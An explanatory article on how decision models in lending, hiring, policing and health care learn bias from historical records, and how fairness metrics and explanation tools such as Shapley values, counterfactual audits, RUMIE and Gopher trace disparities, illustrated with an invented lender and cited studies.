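# Using explanations to find and correct bias that models learn from historical data

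## How models learn discrimination from historical records

Banks, employers, police forces and welfare offices use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a visit or an inspection. Most of these models are built with machine learning. A developer collects records of past cases, each with facts about a person and an outcome, and a program searches for the calculation that best reproduces the outcomes from the facts. The developer then applies that calculation to new people. If prejudice shaped the old outcomes, the calculation will often reproduce that prejudice.

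Developers and auditors look for such bias with tools that explain a model's outputs, for example by listing the inputs that lowered an applicant's score. Some also ask loan officers, applicants or members of the public to mark what looks unfair, and then change the model accordingly. Whether this works depends largely on how the bias got into the model.

### Four routes into a model

A label is the outcome a model learns to predict. When the label is a person's earlier decision, the model learns from any errors in that decision as if they were correct. If the errors differ between groups, the records have label bias. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a report for the Council of Europe, describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, based on its past admissions decisions. The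 program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the school's selectors had.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured the effect by adding a known amount of bias to real data. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale of 4 to 20, as correct. They then raised the men's scores and lowered the women's, and trained a model to predict the altered scores from the application materials, without gender as an input. When the changes averaged 2.5 points, the top fifth of the model's ranking contained almost no women. The average original score of that top fifth also fell, because men with lower original scores had displaced women with higher ones.

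Leaving gender out did not help because other inputs revealed it. Sex, race and age are protected attributes, which means the law restricts treating people differently based on them. A proxy feature is an input that is not itself protected but is correlated with a protected attribute. Proxy features are the second route by which models learn discrimination.

Until September 2017, the student lender Earnest scored refinancing applications partly on the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, alleges that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than White ones. Earnest paid the settlement but denies the allegations. According to the settlement text, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, people chose the scorecard's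 inputs and weights by hand, so the penalty was not learned from data. But the office also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. In this way, decisions made under a hand-made rule can become training labels for a model.

Isley and colleagues derive how much label bias gets through proxy features. In their set-up:

bias of the model = bias it would have with correct labels + 2b × D

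The left side is the average change in predicted score when the same application carries male instead of female names, pronouns and titles. D is how much that switch raises the probability, judged from the inputs, that the applicant is a man. It is 0 if nothing in the inputs indicates gender and 1 if they fully determine it. The estimate for D was 0.91, so about 1.8 points of an injected 2-point gap (b = 1) appeared in the predicted scores. Even with names, pronouns and similar cues removed from the text, a model could still predict gender with an AUC of 81%, meaning that it ranked a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

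A penalty on a proxy feature does not prove that the labels were biased. Amazon's experimental hiring tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to a historical record of men being hired. Isley and colleagues suggest another possible cause. If the inputs omit something that matters for the job and is correlated with gender, the model can use gendered words as a substitute for it, even when every label is fair. An explanation that lists the word and its weight would look the same in both cases, but the repair would be better labels in the first case and better inputs in the second.

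Label bias and proxy features do the most damage when they occur together. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) corrupted the training records of several public datasets and tested the resulting models on unaltered records. In a US census dataset used to predict who earns over $50,000, they relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners. The gap between the shares of high-earning men and high-earning women that the model correctly identified grew from 0.08 to 0.21. In an employment dataset with much weaker proxy features for ethnicity, the same treatment left the corresponding gap at 0.05.

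The third route is unrepresentative records. In the same experiments, deleting 80% of the women from the census training data widened the gap only from 0.08 to 0.09. Having few examples of a group seems to matter less than people usually assume, at least when the remaining examples are a fair sample and correctly labeled.

Real records often fail that condition. A firm learns how candidates turn out only if it interviews them, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a bank never observes repayment by people it refused. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) trained a standard model on a Fortune 500 company's past interviewees to predict who would be hired. On the company's data, it would have cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviews from 9.4% to 4.2%. A second model, which gave extra credit to candidates whose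 chances were harder to estimate from the record, would have raised the share to 24.3%. An estimated 27% of its picks would have ended in a hire, against 10% for the human recruiters and 32% for the standard model. So the standard model passed over many hireable Black and Hispanic applicants.

Records can also contain little information about each person. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) reports that, in US mortgage lending, a widely used credit score predicted default 7 to 9% less well for minority or low-income applicants. Sparse credit files and other differences in the underlying data explained about half of this gap. Training a separate model for each group barely reduced the gap, because a better model cannot supply missing credit history.

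The last route is a target that measures something other than what the decision is about, even if the record is accurate. The best-known case is a US health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes British tools, used in courts and prisons, that predict rearrest. Race is not an input, and two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record get the same prediction. These predictions are even-handed only if the police arrest people of different races at the same rate for the same conduct. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues from data on COMPAS, an American risk-scoring tool, that they probably do not, though it acknowledges that its estimate is not conclusive proof.

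Many researchers, including Isley and colleagues, count a wrong target as a kind of label bias. The distinction is still useful in practice because checking old decisions for mistakes may uncover a biased label, but confirming that arrests took place won't show that arrests are the wrong target.

### Direct and indirect bias, and the law

Bias is direct when it arises through a protected attribute and indirect when it arises through a proxy feature. These terms describe how a model works, and the legal distinction is slightly different. In American usage, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, while disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral rule disproportionately burdens one group, regardless of intent. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes this as a contrast between process and outcome.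 If a lender used postcodes to keep out a racial group, the bias would be indirect, but a court could call it disparate treatment. Disparate impact is not always unlawful, since the organisation may be able to justify the rule.

Whether disparate impact counts as discrimination depends on the statute. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it from the main federal credit discrimination rules effective 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). It still applies to home loans under the Fair Housing Act and under some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

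### An invented lender

A small example makes the rest easier to follow. The lender and all its figures are invented. It scores each applicant with the formula

score = 2 × income in thousands − 10 × career break

where career break is 1 for applicants who have had one and 0 for everyone else. The cut-off for approval is 70. Sex is not an input.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Average income (thousands) | 40 | 36 |
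| Share with a career break | 10% | 50% |
| Average score | 79 | 67 |

The men's average is 2 × 40 − 10 × 0.1 = 79 and the women's is 2 × 36 − 10 × 0.5 = 67, a gap of 12 points. Direct bias is impossible here, but both inputs are correlated with sex, so either could cause indirect bias. Averages alone do not determine how many people meet the cut-off, so we also assume that the lender approves 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women.

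### Measuring a group disparity

A group disparity is a measured difference between groups in a model's scores, decisions or errors. Three measures of it recur in the research.

The demographic parity ratio compares rates of favourable decisions:

demographic parity ratio = lowest group's approval rate ÷ highest group's approval rate

For the invented lender, the ratio of the two groups' rates is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70, where 1 would mean equal rates. The four-fifths rule, a convention from US employment law, treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that fairness researchers have widely adopted the rule.

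The false positive rate looks at errors:

false positive rate = people wrongly flagged ÷ all people for whom the predicted event is not true

The people a fraud model wrongly flags are honest claimants who face an investigation. If a lender's model predicts repayment, the people it wrongly flags are applicants who get a loan and fail to repay it.

The equal opportunity difference concerns the people who deserve the favourable decision. It uses the true positive rate, which for a lender is the share of would-be repayers who get a loan:

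equal opportunity difference = men's true positive rate − women's true positive rate

Zero means that good payers of either sex have the same chance.

All three measures can come out equal across groups only in special cases, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Call the share of a group that would repay its base rate. Then:

approval rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

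Suppose two groups have repayment base rates of 50% and 30%, and a model approves 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in each. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but it approves 50% of the first and 38% of the second, a ratio of 0.76. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that when true and false positive rates are equal across groups, approval rates match only if the base rates match or if the model approves repayers and non-repayers at the same rate, which means it picks repayers no better than chance.

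Requiring an approval to indicate the same chance of repayment in both groups creates another conflict. Suppose 80% of approved applicants in each group repay, and the lender still approves 80% of those who would repay. The false positive rates must then be 20% in the first group and about 9% in the second. Someone has to choose which equality matters most for the decision.

Choosing a fairness metric is harder when the records may be biased. False positive rates and equal opportunity differences measure errors against labels that are assumed to be correct. If the labels are biased, a model that reproduces them exactly will appear to make no errors. The demographic parity ratio does not need these labels, so Ceccon and colleagues recommend demographic parity where reliable outcomes are hard to obtain. But it does not distinguish unfair refusals from justified ones.

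### What counts as an explanation

None of these measures shows which input is responsible. Ferrara describes how a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel out and approval rates are equal across groups. Detecting this requires an explanation, which is an account of how a model's inputs lead to its outputs.

A global explanation covers the whole model, and a local one covers a single decision. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) gave members of the public both kinds. One screen showed how each attribute influenced a loan model's decisions overall, and another let them open individual applications and see the weights behind each decision. For the invented lender, the formula is the global explanation. A local explanation might be that a woman with an income of 36 and a career break scored 62, but would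 have scored 72 and got the loan without the break. This is a counterfactual explanation because it identifies a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision.

Glass-box models have a built-in explanation because a person can read their full calculation. The lender's formula and short decision trees are examples. Larger models combine hundreds of inputs in ways nobody can follow by eye, so developers explain them afterwards with a second program that examines how the outputs respond to the inputs. This program usually produces a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. The most common kind is Shapley values, which most people calculate with software called SHAP.

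An explanation added after a model makes a decision is faithful only if it correctly reports what the model used. The same test applies to reasons that people write down. The Attorney General's Office alleged that when Earnest's staff refused an application, they picked the reasons from a drop-down menu that at various times lacked some of the educational inputs in the company's models. It alleged that if the real reason was missing, staff chose another from the list.

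## How explanation tools trace a disparity to its source

At the invented lender, women score 12 points lower than men on average. The formula has only two inputs, so we can work out how much each contributes to the gap with a few lines of arithmetic. Larger models require software. Some tools assign part of the gap to each input. Others find a change that would have reversed a decision, a group of people who do especially badly, or the training records that led to the disparity.

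### Dividing one score among the inputs

Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a way to share a joint payoff among players. In machine learning, the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between one person's score and the average score. The calculation starts at the average score and fills in the person's values one input at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. The size of a change can depend on which inputs came earlier, so the calculation averages each input's changes over every possible order.

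Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, give the general formula for input j out of p inputs:

value of j = Σ [ |T|! × (p − |T| − 1)! ÷ p! ] × [ v(T and j) − v(T) ]

The sum covers every set T of inputs that leaves out j, and |T| is the number of inputs in T. v(T) is the model's average output when the inputs in T have the person's own values and the rest vary. The term with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in T come before j.

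For a linear formula like the lender's, this reduces to:

value of j = weight × (person's value − average value)

If the lender has equal numbers of male and female applicants, the average income is 38 thousand, 30% of applicants have had a career break, and the average score is 73. For a woman with an income of 36 and a career break:

income: 2 × (36 − 38) = −4

career break: −10 × (1 − 0.3) = −7

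Together, these contributions account for the difference between the average score of 73 and her score of 62. Shapley values always add up to this difference, which makes them convenient for showing how much each input contributed to a score.

The order in which inputs are added makes no difference in a linear formula. The order would matter if the lender deducted 12 points only from people who had both a low income and a career break. When such a person is compared with an applicant who had neither, whichever input is added second accounts for all 12 points, so averaging over the two orders gives 6 to each. The number of sets of inputs doubles with every extra input and passes a million at 20, so software uses shortcuts, such as exploiting the structure of decision trees.

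There are two ways to let "the rest vary". The first draws the missing values from the whole population, regardless of the person's other values, so an input the model ignores always gets zero credit. The second draws them from people who share the values already filled in, so an ignored input can get credit if it is correlated with one the model uses. SHAP usually uses the first method. Mougan and colleagues tried both with linear models on four prediction tasks from US census data, and their fairness test gave almost identical results. In other settings, correlated inputs can make attributions unstable.

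### Dividing the gap between groups

Averaging the attributions within each group splits the lender's gap:

| | Men's average | Women's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +4 | −4 | 8 |
| Career break | +2 | −2 | 4 |
| Total, relative to 73 | +6 | −6 | 12 |

Income accounts for 8 of the 12 points and career breaks for 4. Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's creators, described this method in 2020.

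The same approach works for fairness metrics based on decisions instead of scores. The auditor calculates attributions for the decision itself, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. By comparing each feature's average attribution between the groups, the auditor can split the gap between the lender's approval rates of 60% and 42% among the features. To split the equal opportunity difference, the auditor averages only over people who would have repaid. The demographic parity ratio does not split into a sum, so the auditor has to work with the difference in approval rates. All of this requires individual records, not just averages.

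*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial by SHAP's developers, tests the method on 10,000 simulated borrowers whose true chance of default does not depend on sex. A model predicts default from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. When the simulation under-reports women's incomes by random amounts of up to 30,000, the model predicts higher risk for them, and the decomposition correctly attributes the gap to reported income. But the decomposition would look the same if women really earned less, so someone has to check the income records to find out which is true.

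Label bias was harder to locate. The simulated labels recorded defaults for 30% of women when the true rate was 40%, but no gap in predicted risk appeared between women and men because none of the model's inputs was correlated with sex. When the simulation added a shopping score that was correlated with sex but irrelevant to repayment, women's predicted risk fell below men's, and the decomposition attributed the gap to the shopping score. An auditor could easily conclude that the shopping data were faulty, although the error was in the labels.

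In a further test, the simulation also under-reported women's job histories. This error roughly cancelled the first, leaving an overall gap too small to detect, but the decomposition still showed both parts. The tutorial then retrained the model with sex as an input, for diagnosis only, to tell them apart. The part caused by label bias moved from the shopping score to sex, while the part caused by faulty job histories did not move.

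This works well in the simulation because sex has no real connection with default there. In real records, adding sex does not resolve the ambiguity that Isley and colleagues raised about gendered words, because sex could also be a proxy for a relevant factor missing from the other inputs.

Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, calculate each input's contribution separately for each group and then compare the results. The separate figures help in choosing a repair because they indicate how it would affect each group. Suppose income raises approval rates for both sexes, but more for men. Giving income less weight narrows the gap by lowering both rates. If marital status raises men's approval rate and lowers women's, giving it less weight narrows the gap and raises women's rate.

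They also provide a statistical test of whether an input's contribution differs between groups by more than chance would explain. They applied it to the Adult dataset, an extract of 1994 US census records that researchers use to predict who earns over $50,000. Age, working hours and marital status contributed to the gap between men and women.

### Comparing whole distributions

Comparing two groups' average attributions can miss a disparity entirely. Mougan and colleagues describe a model whose score is X₁ − X₂, where each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One group consists of everyone whose two inputs match, and the other of everyone whose inputs differ. In both groups, half the members have a 1 on each input, so the average attributions are identical. But everyone in the matching group scores 0, while members of the differing group score either 1 or −1. With a cut-off of 1, the model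 would approve half of the differing group and nobody in the matching group.

The Equal Treatment Inspector is a second model that predicts a person's group from all of the first model's attributions for that person, except any to the protected attribute itself. The auditor trains the inspector on some people and tests it on others. If the attributions follow the same pattern in both groups, the inspector does no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5. If it does better, its weights indicate which inputs' attributions helped it distinguish the groups.

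On a model that predicted income from census records, the inspector had an AUC of 0.735 for distinguishing White people from those in the "other" racial category, compared with 0.501 when the researchers assigned people to groups at random. Another model predicted who had a commute of over 20 minutes. Its predictions gave almost no indication of whether someone was Asian or Black, with an AUC of 0.502, but its attributions had an AUC of 0.677. This can happen because differences in attributions can cancel out when the attributions are added up to produce a score. But if the attributions have the same joint distribution in both groups, the scores must also have the same distribution.

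Ferrara, a co-author, regards an inspector that beats chance as proof that the model treats groups differently, but whether it is depends on what counts as different treatment. At the invented lender, the income attribution is 2 × (income − 38), which is income on another scale. An inspector could predict sex from it because male applicants earn more, even though the formula gives every applicant's income the same weight. So a high AUC is evidence that the model relies on inputs correlated with the group, and someone still has to judge whether it should rely on them.

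Predicting the group from the raw inputs would be simpler but would also pick up inputs that the model ignores. In simulations where the model did not use the correlated input, the inspector's score stayed near 0.5, while a test on the raw inputs raised a false alarm.

The AUC also depends on the type of inspector. In one comparison on the same model, a decision tree had an AUC of 0.634 and logistic regression had 0.821. But logistic regression would fail on the example of matching inputs, because it adds up the evidence from each input and cannot detect whether two of them agree. An AUC near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment unless the auditor has tried several kinds of inspector.

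An older test uses only the attribution to the protected attribute. Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, applied it to COMPAS, the American risk-scoring tool. They had no access to the tool itself, so they trained a second model to imitate its scores, with race as an input. They then compared the results with a version in which they had shuffled race at random. The average size of the attribution to race was 0.05, compared with 0.01 for shuffled race. Among people who did not reoffend, the distributions of this attribution for Black and White defendants were 0.100 apart, compared with 0.012 after shuffling. (The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one distribution would have to move to match the other.)

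This test looks for direct bias, so it would find none at the invented lender, which does not use sex, even though women still score 12 points lower. Also, if COMPAS based its scores on proxy features, an imitation of it with access to race could attribute some of their effect to race.

### Changing the facts of a case

An attribution measures how far an input moved a score, but that movement may not have changed the decision. Counterfactual explanations show which changes to the inputs would have changed the decision. For the woman who scored 62, changing her sex makes no difference because sex is not an input. Removing her career break reverses the refusal. With the break, an income of 40 would also have been just enough for approval.

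So one test finds no bias and another finds that a possible proxy feature decided the case. To choose between them, an auditor has to know what else would have been different if she had been a man. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) turned this idea into a definition. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) gives the definition in symbols, which in simplified form are:

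P(Ŷ with A set to a | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the prediction, A is the protected attribute, and X is everything else on record. Both sides of the equation describe the same person. On the right side, A changes from a to a′, and everything that A influences changes accordingly. Calculating that side requires a causal model, a set of assumptions about which facts influence which.

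The invented lender shows how much depends on those assumptions:

| Assumption | Her record as a man | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sex influences neither pay nor career breaks | Income 36, break | 62 (refused) |
| Sex influences career breaks only | Income 36, no break | 72 (approved) |
| Sex influences both | Income 40, no break | 80 (approved) |

The lender's records are compatible with all three rows. The way the lender advertised could have produced the correlations even if sex had no influence on either input. Choosing between the rows requires outside knowledge, for example about who takes time off to care for children. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues more generally that an analyst must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge which are close to the real one.

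A simple way to satisfy the definition is to use only inputs that the protected attribute does not influence, even indirectly. This can be very restrictive. If sex influences both pay and career breaks, the lender would have no inputs left to use.

### An audit of individual decisions

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, avoids the need for a causal model by asking only whether a model's own use of certain inputs changed a decision. The auditor lists the protected attributes and their close proxies, sets them to the values of a privileged group, leaves everything else alone and scores the person again:

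shift = actual score − score after the change

If the person crosses the cut-off, the audit flags the decision. This takes two scores per person and no access to the model's internals.

Barach did not have an employer's system to test, and so trained logistic regression models on public data. On the Adult dataset, an income over $50,000 stood for advancing to the next stage of hiring, and the inputs included sex, race and whether the person was 40 or over. The change of attributes altered 8.0% of decisions. Barach then ranked all decisions in several ways to see which ranking best picked out the altered ones:

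| Ranking by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Size of the shift | 0.963 |
| Closeness to the cut-off | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Share of attribution from protected attributes | 0.265 |

The top result is less impressive than it looks because Barach uses the same rescoring to define an altered decision and to produce the shift. The bottom result, 0.265, is more informative and is much worse than guessing. Barach describes it as a failure of raw attribution magnitude, but the score was the protected attributes' share of the total attribution for a decision.

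The ratio fails because it does not account for the distance to the cut-off. At the invented lender, an applicant with an income of 20 and a career break scores 30. The break's attribution is −7, the same as for the woman who scored 62, but removing it would only raise the score to 40, which is still a refusal. An auditor who lists the decisions with the largest attributions can therefore include many that would be the same without the feature.

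In Barach's test, the change would have turned only 0.9% of decisions from rejections into advancements, and another 7.1% from advancements into rejections. That is odd for a baseline meant to be favourable, and suggests that at least one attribute, perhaps age, had the opposite effect from the one expected in these data.

The ranking could still save reviewers a lot of time on rejected candidates. Checking the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of the reversible rejections, compared with 6% when reviewers selected people by group.

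The itemised explanations were less accurate than the flags. One rejected candidate scored 28.1 and would have scored 66.3 after the change. The explanation accounted for about 21.5 points of this 38-point difference, attributing 9.83 to being female, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race. The audit takes these items from a linear approximation of the model, and Barach acknowledges that such an approximation can leave out part of what a complex model does.

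Reversing every flagged decision raised the ratio of women's advancement rate to men's from 0.078 to 0.449, still well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Barach had classed education and working hours as merit, though both are correlated with the protected attributes. The audit can only test inputs that someone has listed, so at the invented lender it would find nothing unless the auditor had already identified career breaks as a proxy feature.

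### Searching for the worst-treated group

The methods so far compare groups that the auditor has chosen. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Unfair Models by Mining Interpretable Evidence*, developed a method called RUMIE that searches for the group instead. It gives every possible group a discrimination score:

discrimination score = favourable rate among everyone else − favourable rate in the group

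For the invented lender's female applicants, this is 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18.

Checking every combination of attributes would take too long, so RUMIE starts with a formula that gives each person a probability of belonging to the group. It gradually adjusts the formula's weights to increase the discrimination score, and pushes all but a few of them towards zero so that the group is easy to describe. It then converts the result into a short decision tree. The search may miss the worst-off group, but the largest gap is at least as big as the one it finds.

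On the Adult dataset, the tree had a single split, between unmarried people, 4% of whom received a favourable prediction from the model, and married people, 44% of whom did. On a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers, the model predicted a low credit risk for 67% of people who were not male, compared with 87% of men who owned a home and had a short loan.

For COMPAS, the search separated people over 25 with no more than three previous offences from everyone else, with a discrimination score of 0.45. Bajaj and colleagues call this solid evidence of unfairness, but one would expect a tool that predicts reoffending to give higher scores to people with more previous offences. The search maximises a difference in outcomes and does not test whether the difference is justified. It is more useful for suggesting where to look than for establishing discrimination, particularly when every attribute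 is a candidate, as in these tests.

The user also has to set limits on the group's size. In these examples, the group had to contain roughly half the people in the data, which rules out small minorities. Lowering the limit would allow smaller groups, but Ferrara found that standard fairness metrics often flag differences that are just noise when groups are small.

### Finding the training records responsible

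None of these methods explains why a model learned to treat an input as it does. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, look for the cause in the training data. Their tool, Gopher, measures how much a disparity would shrink if the developer removed a set of records and trained the model again:

responsibility = (disparity before − disparity after) ÷ disparity before

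If removing some of the invented lender's records and retraining cut the approval gap from 18 percentage points to 9, those records would have a responsibility of 50%.

Gopher considers only sets of training records that a short description can define, such as "women aged 45 or over". It starts with broad descriptions and narrows the promising ones. Retraining the model without each set would be too slow, so Gopher uses influence functions, which estimate from the existing model how its weights would change if the set were removed. For small sets, this was up to 10,000 times faster than retraining.

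In the German credit data, the protected attribute was age and the model favoured older people. Women aged 45 or over made up 5% of the records, and removing their records and retraining the model reduced the disparity by 55.2%. Removing men of that age who had paid back all their credit, another 6.25% of records, reduced it by 35.8%. Each percentage is the effect of removing one set on its own. Unlike Shapley values, these percentages do not divide up the disparity, and the top three add up to more than 100%.

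A developer can use high responsibility to decide which records to check first, but it does not prove that the records are wrong. Deleting accurate records of older people who repaid their loans would also weaken the link between age and good credit.

The Adult dataset shows why the checking matters. RUMIE, Gopher and the test by Amri-Jouidel and colleagues all pointed towards marital status because the dataset reports household income for married people, a flaw that other researchers had already documented. More of the married people in it are men, so men appear to earn more than they do. A feature attribution would show that marital status raised a prediction, and Gopher identifies groups of records connected with it, but neither can reveal that the income figure is for a household, so finding that out takes someone who knows how the data were collected.

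Gopher can also search for a change to the records that would reduce the disparity. In the Adult data, recording divorced, separated and widowed people aged 45 or over as married reduced it by 13.8%, slightly more than deleting their records did. Such a change would make the records false, so it is better treated as a clue about which field to examine than as a repair.

The influence estimates require a model whose training error changes smoothly as its weights change, which excludes many tree-based models. Even with a small neural network, they greatly underestimated the effect of removing records.

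### Reading a glass-box model directly

With a glass-box model, there is no need to estimate what each input contributed. *InterpretML* (2019) describes the explainable boosting machine, which has this form:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

β₀ is a constant. Each f is a curve that gives the number of points to add or subtract for each value of one input. For yes-or-no outcomes, g converts a probability into a scale on which points can be added. To make a prediction, the program looks up one number on each curve and adds them.

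The program builds the curves from many small decision trees. It fits a small tree using one input, makes a slight correction to that input's curve, moves on to the next input, and goes round again many times. Because each correction is so small, the order of the inputs hardly matters. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains that developers usually shift each curve so that its average over the population is zero. The invented lender's formula then becomes:

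score = 73 + 2 × (income − 38) − 10 × (career break − 0.3)

The two terms after 73 are exactly the Shapley values calculated earlier. In a model that only adds up separate curves, reading a feature's curve gives the same answer as calculating its attribution, so an auditor can divide a group gap among the features without further software.

Some versions also include terms for pairs of inputs, such as one that makes a career break count for more at low incomes. Part of an input's effect could then move between its own curve and a pair term without changing any prediction. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) describes a step called purification, which removes this ambiguity by moving as much of the effect as possible into the single-input curves.

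A curve can look more certain than it is, especially where records are few. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out that measuring this uncertainty has required refitting the model many times, which makes it hard to know which inputs matter. They change the fitting procedure to average the trees instead of adding them up, and derive the uncertainty mathematically. This helps an auditor distinguish a real penalty at certain incomes from a random dip in the curve.

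Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine to check welfare applications. People can read such a model, but its proxy features are not necessarily obvious. For example, the hypothetical lender's curve for career breaks shows a 10-point penalty but doesn't show who takes those breaks.

### What each tool needs

The tools require different kinds of access, and most need each person's protected attribute, even if the model does not use it.

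| Tool | Access needed | Is the protected attribute needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley split of a group gap | Scores for altered inputs | Yes, for the people tested |
| Equal Treatment Inspector | Scores for altered inputs | Yes, for the people tested |
| Attribution to the protected attribute | The model, or an imitation of it | Yes, as an input |
| Changing one input | Two scores per person | Only to test a change in that attribute |
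| Counterfactual fairness | The model and a causal model | Yes |
| RUMIE | Decisions and people's attributes | Only if the search is to consider it |
| Gopher | Training data and the model's internals | Yes, for the people tested |
| Explainable boosting machine | The model itself | Not for reading the curves, but yes for a group gap |

An outside auditor may have only a file of past decisions and no way to test the model with altered inputs. For such cases, *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) proposes measuring how much information about the protected attribute appears in both an input and the decision. This identifies inputs that could have contributed to the disparity, but it cannot confirm that the model used them. It also requires data on the protected attribute.

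A lender that doesn't record its applicants' sex could still tell the woman in the example that her career break lowered her score by 7 points relative to the average, and that she would have got the loan without the break. But it could not learn from its own files that half of its female applicants have had a career break, compared with a tenth of the men.

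## Why explanations can miss discrimination

A lender can record its applicants' sex, run suitable explanation software and still overlook discrimination in its model. Sometimes the explanation is inaccurate. Even an accurate explanation can mislead, because it covers only how the model's inputs lead to its output, and the discrimination may have another cause.

### When the model predicts the wrong thing

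US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose the patients. Such algorithms score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the largest of these algorithms.

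The study used the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider whether those above the 55th would benefit.

Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. To estimate the effect on access, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

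The algorithm predicted health-care costs, and the US spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* gives some of the researchers' suggested reasons. People of colour are more likely to have low incomes, and poorer patients tend to use medical services less even when insured, partly because of time and distance. So accurate cost records could still understate Black patients' needs.

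The averages for the whole sample show why common checks could have missed this:

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score (percentile) | 50 | 52 |
| Yearly cost | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Outpatient visits per year | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits per year | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Black patients' average score was two percentile points higher, and they made up 18% of the programme but only 12% of the yearly records in the sample. By demographic parity, the algorithm looks fair or even favourable to them. A Shapley split of the gap in average scores would have divided up only that two-point advantage.

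An explanation of one patient's score would probably have looked just as reassuring. It might have listed hospital stays and large bills, which predict future costs and also look like sensible signs of medical need.

The researchers found the bias by checking whether a score meant the same thing for both groups:

average health at score R, White patients = average health at score R, Black patients

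This test requires a measure of health that does not depend on spending. The researchers used diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs from medical records. Comparing the scores only with later costs would have tested the algorithm against the same faulty target.

Obermeyer said that repairing the algorithm required changing only what it predicts, without new data or a more advanced model, according to Mic's *Popular health care algorithm shows bias against Black patients, study finds*. The team tried several alternative targets and judged them by how much they reduced Black patients' excess of chronic conditions at the same score, as NIHCM's *Research Insights* describes.

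Training a model on the wrong target can even reverse the direction of an input's effect on its predictions. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, discuss models that predict arrests as a stand-in for crime. Suppose that police make an arrest for one offence in five in one neighbourhood and one in ten in another. If two people have three arrests each, the one in the first neighbourhood has committed roughly 15 offences and the one in the second roughly 30. Arrest records partly reflect chance, so their future offending will probably differ by less than a factor of two, while the chance of arrest per offence still differs by a factor of two. The person in the heavily policed neighbourhood is therefore less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again.

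A model trained on arrests will add points to a person's risk score for living in a heavily policed neighbourhood. This makes it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime. A feature attribution would correctly show the added points, and a developer who checked the model against arrest records would conclude that the feature was useful.

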